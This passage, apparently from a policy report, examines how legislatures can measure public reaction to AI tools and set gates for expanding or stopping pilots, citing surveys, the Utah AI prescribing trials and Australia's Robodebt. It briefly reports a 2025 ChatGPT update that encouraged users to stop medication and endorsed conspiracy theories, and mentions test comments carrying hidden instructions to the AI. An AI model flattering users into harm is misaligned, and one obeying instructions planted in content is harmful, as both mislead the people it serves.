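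These objections are weaker where people still hold the discussion themselves and AI only supports it. In Deschutes County, Oregon, 30 residents met over two weekends in 2024 to discuss youth homelessness. AI transcribed their conversations and helped the facilitators make sense of them, and the residents agreed on 23 recommendations. In Chile, an automated facilitator divided speaking time among 514 people who met online during the pandemic. Neither example shows that AI improved the discussion.

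The critics' case is also weaker where nobody would probably read most of the comments without AI. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, a task Weinberg thinks city governments usually lack the resources to do. A rough summary may serve residents better than leaving most responses unread, especially if staff check a sample for arguments the AI missed.

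## Measuring how the public reacts

An institution that wants public reactions to guide its next step has to decide which reactions to measure. The same resident may tell a pollster that AI has no place in parliament, use the parliament's chatbot the next day, and then accept a housing law without knowing that a model summarised the comments on it.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | How it can mislead |
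|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Survey questions about AI in politics | Answers depend on the wording, and many people have never thought about the subject |
| Choice in an experiment | They vary a description at random and compare the answers | The situation is imaginary, so choosing costs nothing |
| Behaviour | Records of who takes part, opts out or complains | People may not know that AI is involved or that they have an alternative |
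| Acceptance by losers | They ask people on the losing side whether the decision was fair and whether they will comply | People can accept an unfair procedure that they don't understand |

### Opinions about AI in politics

Surveys tend to find more support for AI that helps politicians than for AI that replaces them. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analysed survey answers from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan, collected in November 2024. Respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The average rating for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions was 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan, compared with 1.40 and 2.21 for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Nearly four in five British respondents gave the second use the lowest rating.

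Even the more popular use scored below the midpoint of 3. But the researchers left out people who skipped a question or answered "don't know". That removed about a quarter of the British sample, so the averages describe people who already had a view. The word "robots" may also have lowered support, since it suggests a machine serving as a minister more than a program that sorts grant applications. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara later found, in *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), that people in both countries were relatively open to AI in routine administrative work.

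Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) asked how much weight AI should have beside other decision-makers, which is closer to what a parliament needs to know when it sets AI's level of authority. In the three British studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They did not want to exclude it entirely, but preferred that it advise these groups. They also found it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

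These preferences support starting with advisory uses, but they don't show that people would be happy with an advisory system in practice. A clerk with 96 seconds per case may give the AI's advice far more weight than the respondents had in mind.

### Where the 58% figure comes from

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs regular surveys and online discussions about AI around the world, seems to have found much more enthusiasm. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its work in 2025, reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives.

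Other publications from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) contradict the review's 58% figure. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. When CIP asked directly whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf, only 37% agreed. CIP reports almost the same result, 36.6%, from its ninth round, which covered 1,103 people in 69 countries. The 58% in the review is therefore probably a trust figure attached to the wrong question.

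The trust figure is also uncertain. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives a third version, in which 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. If the figure comes from there, and people could answer only yes or no, then between 30% and 58% trusted the chatbot but not the officials, depending on how many trusted both.

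Wording probably explains part of the remaining gap between 37% agreement worldwide and near-total refusal in Britain. A person can believe that AI would make better decisions and still object to giving it the power, just as many voters think that some judge or professor would govern better than the winner of the last election but don't want to cancel the election. CIP also asked people to compare AI with their representatives, so a low opinion of politicians raises CIP's figure, while Pickering and colleagues asked about AI without that comparison.

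The samples differ as well. CIP's participants come from dozens of countries, presumably including some where people have good reason to distrust their government. They answer through an online interface that uses AI, which may put off people who dislike AI. Most people also think of a chatbot as separate from its maker. CIP's research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that 36.9% of participants distrust AI companies but only 15.5% distrust AI chatbots. Support would probably have been lower if the question had named the company running the system.

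*What does the public think about AI*, a guide from the research organisation GovAI, warns that the exact question, the sample and the date heavily affect the results of polls about AI. A parliament that quotes a percentage from such a poll should therefore publish all three with it.

### Experiments with descriptions of AI

Survey experiments avoid part of the wording problem by testing the wording itself. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an organised public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. In the descriptions, AI did three of the tasks, chosen at random, and humans did the other three.

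When AI did the task, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower, and they rated the quality of the discussion 0.29 points lower. Both effects were small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, but they varied a lot with people's attitudes. The loss of interest grew by 0.13 points for each additional point in someone's rating of the risks of AI. It would therefore range from 0.04 points for someone two points less worried than average to 0.56 points for someone two points more worried.

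Respondents' views also depended on the AI's task. They were about as happy with AI fact-checkers as with human ones, but they were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions or organised arguments. This is a problem for the housing committee, whose model does that kind of work.

The experiment also shows a weakness of hypothetical questions. People with full-time jobs expressed more interest in taking part than others, although they presumably have less free time. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that lack of time matters less when nobody has to give up time to answer. They also note that the people who used the Habermas Machine liked its work, so reading about AI may produce a worse reaction than using it. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have used the AI, so a bad first impression can still keep them away.

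If AI discourages sceptics from taking part, the records of a pilot can make it look more popular than it is. Suppose half the residents of a town are sceptical of AI and half are optimistic. With a human facilitator, 20% of each group takes part. With an AI facilitator, 20% of the optimists still take part, but only 10% of the sceptics do. If 80% of optimists and 40% of sceptics are satisfied with either kind of meeting, satisfaction among participants rises from 60% to 67%, even though nobody has become more satisfied and the sceptics have lost some influence. The town would notice this only if it also recorded who stayed away.

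Advocates of staged deployment hope that experience will help people judge AI better. In a related experiment in the *British Journal of Political Science*, Margalit and Raviv randomly assigned over 1,500 workers to a human or an AI "boss" that gave them tasks. Across three rounds of surveys, having an AI boss affected how well people worked but not what they thought about AI in public decisions. Information about the technology did change their attitudes, even when it conflicted with their own experience. Working for an AI is different from being governed with one, but a committee should not assume that a smooth pilot will win people over. It should also record major news about AI during the pilot, since a scandal elsewhere could change opinion more than the pilot does.

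### When trust and control move in opposite directions

A single approval question can miss part of the public's reaction. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some read about human officials, and others read about AI that did routine work and brought clear benefits. Those who read about the helpful AI trusted government more (3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21), but they also felt more strongly that people were losing control over government decisions (by 0.36 points).

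Other participants read the same benefits and one extra paragraph about a risk. The paragraph said either that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not fully challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how the AI reached them. All three versions lowered trust below the level for human officials. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4, and between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

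A ministry could use the first description to report that AI raises trust, and its critics could use another to report that AI destroys it. Wuttke and colleagues suspect that opinion outside the experiment may change in the same way, with AI succeeding at first and then losing legitimacy as people learn about the risks. The experiment can't confirm this because it compares different people who each read a few paragraphs and doesn't follow the same people over several years. Its results are still a good reason to ask about trust and control separately, and to ask again after people have heard the case against the system.

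The public may be more sensitive to AI in lawmaking than to AI in a tax office. Avery (2025), in *AI and the Erosion of Law’s Moral Authority*, ran a survey and two experiments, one on court rulings and one on statutes. The more AI had contributed to a law, the less moral authority participants gave it. A drafting pilot that measured only the hours saved would miss this effect. But most people never learn who drafted a clause, and they might also think less of it if they knew a lobbyist had. A parliament repeating the experiment could compare reactions to AI drafting and lobbyist drafting.

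### The price of disclosure

Telling people that AI was used can itself lower trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews the evidence, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less once that person disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a sense that the use was not legitimate.

The effect of disclosing AI use on trust may depend on how much the disclosure explains. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) tested news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Not every disclosure lowered trust, and about two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. The study had only 40 participants, too few to settle how much detail is best.

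A parliament that starts to label its AI-assisted documents might therefore see its trust rating fall just as its conduct improves. The fall would not be a good reason to remove the labels. The earlier rating is a poor baseline because people wrongly believed the procedure was entirely human. It would be better to compare two groups who both know about the AI, only one of which gets a clear explanation of what it did and who checked it.

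### Asking people about one specific tool

Respondents to general polls have to imagine the tool they are judging. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a survey of more than 2,000 British adults in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41% believed that AI was dangerous and should not be used there. The makers of a consultation tool can't learn from these figures what to change.

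Nesta, the British research foundation behind that survey, has developed a process that lets members of the public assess one tool at a time. An independent expert first reviews the tool against a standard list of risks, using documents such as pilot evaluations. Nesta turns the review into short videos and has them checked for accuracy and balance. Small groups then watch the videos with a facilitator, discuss the tool's benefits and risks, and say which safeguards matter most. They answer questions about their attitudes at the start and the end. Nesta summarises the results on a label for public bodies considering the tool, and publishes a report with the developer's response.

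In May and June 2025, 144 people assessed the first tool, Consult, in 18 workshops, half of them online. Nesta later added Magic Notes, which reduces paperwork for social workers, and the total rose to 281 people in 36 workshops. Nesta reports that both developers accepted all the public's recommendations, and that taking part increased people's confidence in the public sector's use of AI.

This is more useful than a poll because it produces reasons and requests that a developer can act on. But accepted recommendations may not be carried out, so somebody should check a year later. The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because people may have learned that Consult was safer than they feared, or they may have enjoyed being consulted by friendly experts. A comparison group that discussed a different public service for the same length of time would help distinguish these explanations.

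The participants' views can't be treated as public opinion either. They had spent far longer thinking about Consult than most citizens ever will. With 144 people, a result of 50% also has a margin of error of at least eight points. A parliament could use the workshops to find out what informed people object to, then use a larger survey to find out how many others share the objection. The label is only advisory, so a public body that wants the process to have influence should say beforehand what it will do if participants reject the tool.

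### Pooling reports of harm

A workshop happens once, so it can miss problems that appear only after months of use. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent way for people to report bad experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when certain patterns appeared.

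One model is the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report proves little, because people also fall ill by coincidence. But if a condition appears more often than normal after a particular vaccine, regulators investigate a possible link.

AI companies already respond to complaints informally. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Many users posted examples online, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that social media works best for exposing problems that are widespread and entertaining. A fault that affects a few hundred people who write to a housing committee is unlikely to attract much attention there.

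Suppose 200 of the committee's 4,000 comments come from people writing in a second language. The committee invites complaints about the AI summary and receives 60, half of them from this group. Only 1.5% of all participants complained, but the rate was 15% among second-language writers and 0.8% among everyone else. The committee should then compare the summary with the second-language writers' original comments, because the complaints alone don't prove what went wrong.

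The method depends on people noticing the harm. Somebody whose argument was left out of a summary can't report it without seeing the summary, so the committee would need to send participants a link to it. People who distrust the authorities may also not bother to complain. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. An organised group could also flood the system with false reports. A supplier running the system would have an interest in explaining complaints away, so a parliament might have an ombudsman run it instead. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

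### When approval rises but the losers turn away

Suppose a city uses an AI mediator in a dispute over whether to close a street to cars. It surveys 1,000 people before the trial and a new sample of 1,000 afterward, asking whether they approve of how the city makes such decisions. Half the people in each sample are on the side that ends up losing. Approval rises from 52% to 56%, and the city announces that the trial was a success.

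| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 52% | 56% | +4 points |
| People whose side won | 64% | 82% | +18 points |
| People whose side lost | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

The average rises because the winners' gain is larger than the losers' loss. But winners have good reason to like a procedure that gave them what they wanted. The more demanding test is whether the losers will still respect the decision. Political scientists call this losers' consent. Losers who don't respect the decision may ignore the rule, fight it in court or stop taking part. The gap between the two sides has also grown from 24 points to 52, so the street now divides people more than before.

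Random error further weakens the city's announcement. With samples of this size, the overall rise of four points has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it could be due to chance. The fall of ten points among the losers has a margin of about 5.9 points, so it is probably real.

The figures don't yet show that the AI caused the fall, because losing usually makes people think less of a procedure. The city should compare these losers with people who lost a similar dispute under a human mediator. Before announcing the decision, it should also record which side each person supports, because people may misremember their position afterwards. When it decides whether to expand the trial, the city should report the losers' approval separately, whatever the overall figure.

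In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better process can make losing a vote easier to accept. They asked 181 Americans to vote on proposals such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, then told every participant that the decision had gone against them. Some had first explored a map of other participants, where they could listen to people on different sides describe the experiences behind their views. Some had also given a long interview to an AI.

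Among people who had not given an interview, seeing the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The map did not noticeably change people's positions on the policies, so they seem to have accepted the decisions more readily without coming to agree with them.

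Interviewing people made them feel more heard, but it also reduced the map's effect on trust to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process may have reacted more strongly to losing. An institution that asks citizens for a lot of their time should expect the same reaction, and should not assume that people who feel heard will accept the result.

### Acceptance and rightful authority

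The researchers also staged the map in that experiment. They chose which profiles each participant saw so that the group appeared to disagree with that participant, in line with the false result. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but it means that people's trust rose in decisions that no majority had made. A government could use the same technique to make a rigged consultation look fair, which would improve its acceptance figures.

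The level of public acceptance does not prove whether an authority is rightful. Acceptance may be high because people have given up expecting anything better. It may also be low for something people are entitled to. For example, a majority might dislike a translation tool that lets a minority follow parliament, but the minority would still have a good claim to the tool.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that regulators should aim for legitimacy as well as safety, because a system can perform well and still provoke resistance. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in its measured sense, meaning whether people accept an AI system's authority. The law can't make people accept that authority, but it can provide the conditions for acceptance. Abiri proposes that institutions people already recognise should make the rules for AI and explain them in familiar terms, and that people should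 be able to challenge the results before an impartial reviewer.

The housing committee could vote on the rules for its model in a public session, publish a one-page explanation, and let anyone ask an official outside the project to review how the summary treated their comment. The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues gives some support for allowing such reviews, since people reacted badly when they read that they could not fully challenge AI decisions. It does not show that a right of appeal would restore their trust.

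Good procedures also can't resolve every objection. Abiri cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online posts somewhat like a court. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta's having so much power over public speech. A parliament that relies on a company's model could face the same objection to the company's power, however fair its appeals process is.

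A more basic problem is that there may be no settled public reaction to measure. Dewey thought that a public forms when people realise that a problem affects them all and begin to act on it together. How people are represented helps shape what kind of public they become. A poll treats citizens as separate individuals and adds up their first answers. A workshop brings strangers together for a few hours. Members of tenants' associations, unions and parties keep meeting, bargain with opponents and can hold leaders to a promise. If a city consults only through an AI system that collects comments one by one, it may find no organised opposition partly because it gave people no chance to organise.

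In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes the debate over an algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but patients and donors' families joined later, and the groups disagreed about what was fair. They took about ten years to reach a compromise that most could accept. No survey at the start could have measured support for that compromise, because nobody had thought of it yet. An institution should therefore treat its first measurements of public reaction as provisional, and invite responses from existing groups as well as individuals.

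Officials should not dismiss an unpopular system's critics as uninformed. In the survey by Pickering and colleagues, British graduates were more favourable than other people to AI that helps politicians. But once the researchers allowed for general attitudes to AI, graduates were less favourable to AI that makes decisions in place of politicians. Their objection looks more like a view about who should govern than a fear of unfamiliar technology, and better software would not resolve it.

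Unpopularity may also reveal a harm that the designers overlooked, and it is a sign that people may not cooperate. In a democracy, citizens are entitled to refuse a way of being governed even if it would work well. Not every unfavorable poll should stop a system, since reading a single paragraph can change people's opinions, and minorities have rights that majorities can't vote away. But if most people still oppose a system after a fair explanation, its supporters should have to defend it in public, and elected representatives should vote openly on whether to continue.

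## Deciding whether to expand, change or stop

After two bills, the housing committee has to vote on the future of its language model. By then some members will like the model and others will regret agreeing to it, and both groups can find support in almost any set of results. A gate helps because the committee writes down, before members take sides, what it will measure, which figures lead to expansion and which to a stop, who decides, and what it will publish.

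### Numbered gates in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah is a clear example of such a gate. In October 2026 the state began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and prescribes skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions after the AI has issued them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

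A bad system could reach the required number of patients just by staying in use, so the state also sets quality standards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. A pilot can apply to move on only if the physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", which are cases it must refuse or hand to a person, such as a pregnant patient. A severe adverse event triggers an immediate pause and puts every prescription back under physician review.

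The two accounts differ on the last stage, where the state describes monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. The signed contract should settle such questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the safety protocol part of the contract and allows only written changes signed by every party.

The two quality standards are not equally demanding. If physicians would agree with a system only 90% of the time in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases. Perhaps only ten of those 100 patients should trigger a hard stop. A system that misses a quarter of such patients in the long run, a much worse fault, would also have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The state's requirement of "hundreds of cases" helps, and testers could also add invented patients whom the AI should refuse.

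Utah has already had to revise one of its gates. In an earlier pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a physician wrote. It could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 for each group of medicines, which makes sense because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence of how the AI handles antidepressants. Changing a gate during a pilot is risky because people can set the new threshold to fit the results. It is acceptable if the institution publishes the reason and applies the new rule only to later cases.

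In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to shut down the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). State officials replied that they consult practising specialists about every healthcare agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals before they are approved. A parliament could avoid a similar dispute by showing its clerks and opposition members the draft criteria for expanding, changing or stopping a pilot before the pilot starts.

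The Nolla pilot is too new to show that its gates work. Medicine is also an easier case in some ways, because a physician can judge one prescription by looking at one patient, whereas someone checking a summary of comments for missing arguments has to read all the comments.

### A gate for the housing committee

The two bills covered by the committee's permission can serve as the first stage. In this stage, staff read every comment and approve the model's summary before members see it. In the second stage, which covers the next four bills, members get the summary immediately, and staff check it against all the comments before the committee votes. In the third stage, staff read a random 10% of the comments on each bill and every comment whose author complains about the summary.

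At the end of each stage, an outside evaluator fills in the table below. The figures are illustrative, and another committee might choose different ones.

| Measure | Expand | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the model missed, out of 300 that people identified without seeing its work | 36 or fewer | More than 60 |
| Rare arguments missed, out of 40 | 8 or fewer | More than 16 |
| Extra share of arguments missed when the writer used a second language | Under 5 points | Over 10 points |
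| Planted mistakes that staff caught, out of 50 | 40 or more | Fewer than 25 |
| Arguments in the approved summary that nobody had made | None | Any that affected a vote |

The model has to meet every condition in the middle column to advance, and any one result in the last column ends its use. With any other outcome, it stays at the same stage while the committee fixes the problem and repeats the test once.

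The threshold of 36 missed arguments is 12% of 300. Staff working alone miss 15% in this example, and the committee wants the model to do better because each expansion reduces how much people read. A model with a true miss rate of 15%, the same as staff, would pass by luck about 8% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 10% would pass about 89% of the time. With a threshold of 10%, the better model would fail almost half the time. Planners can do this calculation before the trial, and should check more comments if the risk of passing a model no better than staff or failing a better one is too high.

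Requiring a model to pass more tests also makes it more likely that a good one will be rejected. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. A committee that keeps adding conditions to satisfy every member may set a standard that hardly any useful tool can meet.

The committee should expand use of the model only after the evaluator has reported and the committee has voted in public to do so. The chief clerk or the evaluator should be able to order a pause immediately, without a vote. If the committee does not vote, use of the model should stop, just as a power lapses under a sunset clause unless it is renewed.

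The committee should publish the criteria the model must meet before the first comment arrives. A month before the vote, it should publish the results on every measure, the exact model version, examples of what the model missed, and any disagreement between the evaluator and the staff. It should publish them whether the model passes or fails, because other parliaments can learn as much from a failure.

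Staff also need to be able to report problems without looking bad. Utah tells participating companies to treat handing a case to a person as the AI working correctly, and says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing from handing over fewer cases. If a committee praised its staff for making few corrections to AI summaries, they would soon make fewer, regardless of how good the summaries were.

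### Checking too often

If a trial can be stopped as soon as the results look good, each extra check raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. At the usual 5% significance level, a single test of a tool that has no effect has a 5% chance of giving a statistically significant result. Testing five times, at equal intervals as the data accumulate, raises the chance of at least one such result to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five tests on entirely separate data, because later tests include earlier data and their results therefore often agree.

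Testing the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false success, which a single test on the planned end date avoids. If the committee wants the option to expand early, it can run several tests and require stronger evidence at each one. The statistician Stuart Pocock calculated in 1977 that five tests, each at about the 1.6% significance level, keep the overall risk of a false success at 5%.

Evaluators should still watch for harm continuously. If they stop a safe tool by mistake, the committee temporarily returns to staff-written summaries, which is usually much less serious than leaving a harmful tool in use until the scheduled date. Pausing a tool can therefore require less evidence than expanding its use.

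### Why good results shrink

Even a properly timed test can overstate the benefits, especially if a parliament relies on successes reported elsewhere. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studies nudges, small changes to how a government presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. It compares trials in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest "nudge units" working with governments in the United States.

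The nudges published in journals raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while those run by nudge units raised it by an average of 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

Selective publication inflates results. If a letter really raises tax payments by 1.4 points, and a small trial estimates that effect with a standard error of 2 points, the result is statistically significant only if the estimate is above about 3.9 points. If journals publish only significant results, the estimate in every published success for this letter will be at least 2.8 times the true effect.

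The two groups of trials mostly tested different nudges, so these figures do not show that a nudge loses five sixths of its effect when a government adopts it. But a gate selects for strong results, much as a journal does. A parliament that tries ten tools in small pilots and expands the three with the best figures will have picked some that were just lucky. It should expect their results to fall, and measure them again after expansion.

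A pilot's location can also make a policy look more effective than it would be nationally. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, analysed China's policy trials since 1980 and found that most took place in favourable sites. Local politicians also put in extra effort during the trials that nobody could repeat when the policy went national. The earlier working-paper version found that more than 80% of trials favoured places with more developed economies.

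The central government did not fully correct for either problem. Trials in favourable places were substantially more likely to become national policy, even though part of their success came from the place. Politicians with more to gain in their careers also ran trials differently from their colleagues, which could affect the results.

In a parliament, the favourable sites are the committees that volunteer, which is another reason to choose the first committees by lot. A supplier can also make the results look better by sending engineers to sit with those committees. If the engineers spend 40 hours a month on one committee, supporting 30 committees in the same way would take 1,200 hours a month, which the supplier is unlikely to provide. The parliament could therefore decide whether to expand using only results from the last two months of the pilot, during which the supplier would give no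 more help than it would after full expansion.

### When the model changes

If the supplier replaces the language model between the first stage and the second, the committee will expand a system it has never tested.

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful, so the gate should specify what each change requires:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or new version of the same model | All past cases, then a blind comparison on the next bill |
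| New instructions to the model | All past cases |
| New language, subject or type of document | A first stage for that material, with staff reading everything |
| More authority for the output, or less checking by staff | The full gate |
| New screen layout for staff | The test with planted mistakes |

The set of past cases can start with the committee's 4,000 housing comments, which staff have already analysed. It should include rare arguments, comments in poor English and a few comments with hidden instructions to the AI. The evaluator runs the old and new models several times each on the same comments, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and then compares the answers argument by argument.

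A new model can find more arguments in total than the old one and still miss some that the old one found. If the old model found 270 of 300 arguments and the new one finds 273, the new one may have found 15 that the old model missed and missed 12 that the old model found. If nine of those 12 came from people writing in a second language, the committee should not switch until somebody has fixed the fault.

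A fixed set of test comments becomes less reliable with use. Staff may adjust the model's instructions until it does well on those comments, and published comments may have been in the model's training data. The evaluator should therefore keep some cases secret and add new ones from each bill. If many models are tested on one set, one may pass by luck, which is also the risk of checking results too often. A fresh blind comparison guards against such lucky passes.

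Old comments cannot show how people will react to a new model. Staff may check a more fluent model's summaries less carefully even if it makes as many mistakes, so the committee should repeat the planted-mistake test every few months. The contract should also require the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available until the new one passes. If the supplier refuses, the committee needs to be able to return to staff-written summaries while it tests the replacement.

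### Whether governments act on results

Good criteria for expanding, changing or stopping a trial are of little use if nobody follows them. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024) checked what 30 US cities did after running 73 randomised trials with a nudge unit. The trials mostly tested letters and emails, which are easy to change, and the average nudge raised the outcome by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 15%. The cities later adopted a nudge from only about 27% of the trials.

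Some of those refusals were sensible, because some nudges had not worked. But the strength of the evidence had only a limited influence on adoption. Whether the city already sent the letter mattered much more. Cities adopted the nudge in about two thirds of the trials that changed an existing letter, and in about one in eight of those that introduced a new one. An existing letter already has a budget and somebody whose job is to send it.

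Research on Brazilian mayors is more encouraging. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. Many officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they got them. Telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. On average, though, officials gave as much weight to studies from rich countries as to studies from poor ones, so they may not have thought much about whether a result would hold where they live.

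Together these findings suggest that officials will use evidence if it reaches them and fits something they already do. The housing committee could therefore test the model within its normal procedure for handling comments, and put the decision to expand, change or stop on the agenda of a meeting it has to hold anyway. Expansion should still require a vote, because this approach makes it easier to keep a bad tool as well as to adopt a good one.

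Many parliaments may prefer to let another parliament run the trial. If a trial costs €600,000 and its results are worth €400,000 to each of five parliaments, the results are worth €2 million in total. But a parliament that paid for the trial alone would lose €200,000, so each does best if another goes first. Steven Callander and Bård Harstad model this problem in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015). In their model, districts that choose their own policies pick ones that suit their neighbours less well, to discourage the neighbours from copying them for free. As a result, other places learn less from the trials than they could.

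Callander and Harstad suggest that a central government should let districts experiment first and require a common policy afterwards. Districts then compete to have their own version chosen, so they have more reason to run a trial and to pick a policy others could use. National parliaments have no central government above them, and few would accept an order to adopt a common AI system. They could still split the cost, at €120,000 each in this example, and agree on common measures before starting.

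### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an institution can run a pilot, get a clear warning from it and expand anyway. The scheme, which used simple automated rules and no language model, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they declared.

The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Anyone with irregular work could then appear to owe money. For example, someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and correctly claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were on benefits. The law required the department to use people's actual income in each fortnight. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not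 comply with the law.

According to the overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A pilot began in April 2015. Staff still handled the cases, but they used the tax records to raise a debt if a person did not respond.

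Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department. Some of the others had moved house or no longer checked the account the department wrote to. The Commission called the result "alarming", according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. At full scale, this response rate meant about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong.

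The department released an online version to a limited group in July 2016 and launched it fully in September. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot, and the department had not tested the screens on the people who would have to use them. The department went from including about 1,000 people in the last part of the limited release to sending 20,000 notices a week. Under the old system, staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

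Staff warned managers that the system was producing incorrect debts. During 2016, managers sent the minister figures on completed reviews and savings but left out the staff's concerns. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister about the errors, and newspapers soon reported on many people who had received false demands. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

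The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had a chance to end the scheme in 2017, but officials concealed important information, and in April the Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while the proposal was going to Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

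The Australian government stopped raising Robodebt debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process did not comply with the law. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

A gate requiring, say, 80% of people to respond before expansion would probably have caught the problem in 2015. But the department judged success by the number of reviews and the money saved, and the scheme did well on both, so it might have written a different gate. The government had also committed itself too early. In its May 2015 budget, when the pilot was about a month old, it forecast that the wider package would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Stopping would have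 left a budget shortfall. A parliament that tests AI should not count any savings until the tool has passed its gate.

Meeting a threshold in the pilot could not have made the scheme lawful, so its legality had to be settled before the pilot began. The decision to expand, change or stop also depends on accurate figures, and officials misled the body that was supposed to check them. The Royal Commission recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. An auditor with access to the pilot's records could have counted the people who had not replied.

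## Steering by elections, referendums and citizens' assemblies

When officials ignore the results of a trial, as they did with Robodebt, voters can still replace the politicians in charge. Voters can also influence a trial earlier, by electing candidates who promise or oppose certain uses of AI, by voting on a specific use in a referendum, or through a citizens' assembly that advises on the trial or sets its terms.

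| Route | What a government learns | How clearly it concerns AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who promise or oppose AI | Which programme voters prefer | Clearly only if AI is most of the programme |
| Judging a government after a trial | Whether voters are satisfied overall | Hardly at all, unless the trial became a scandal |
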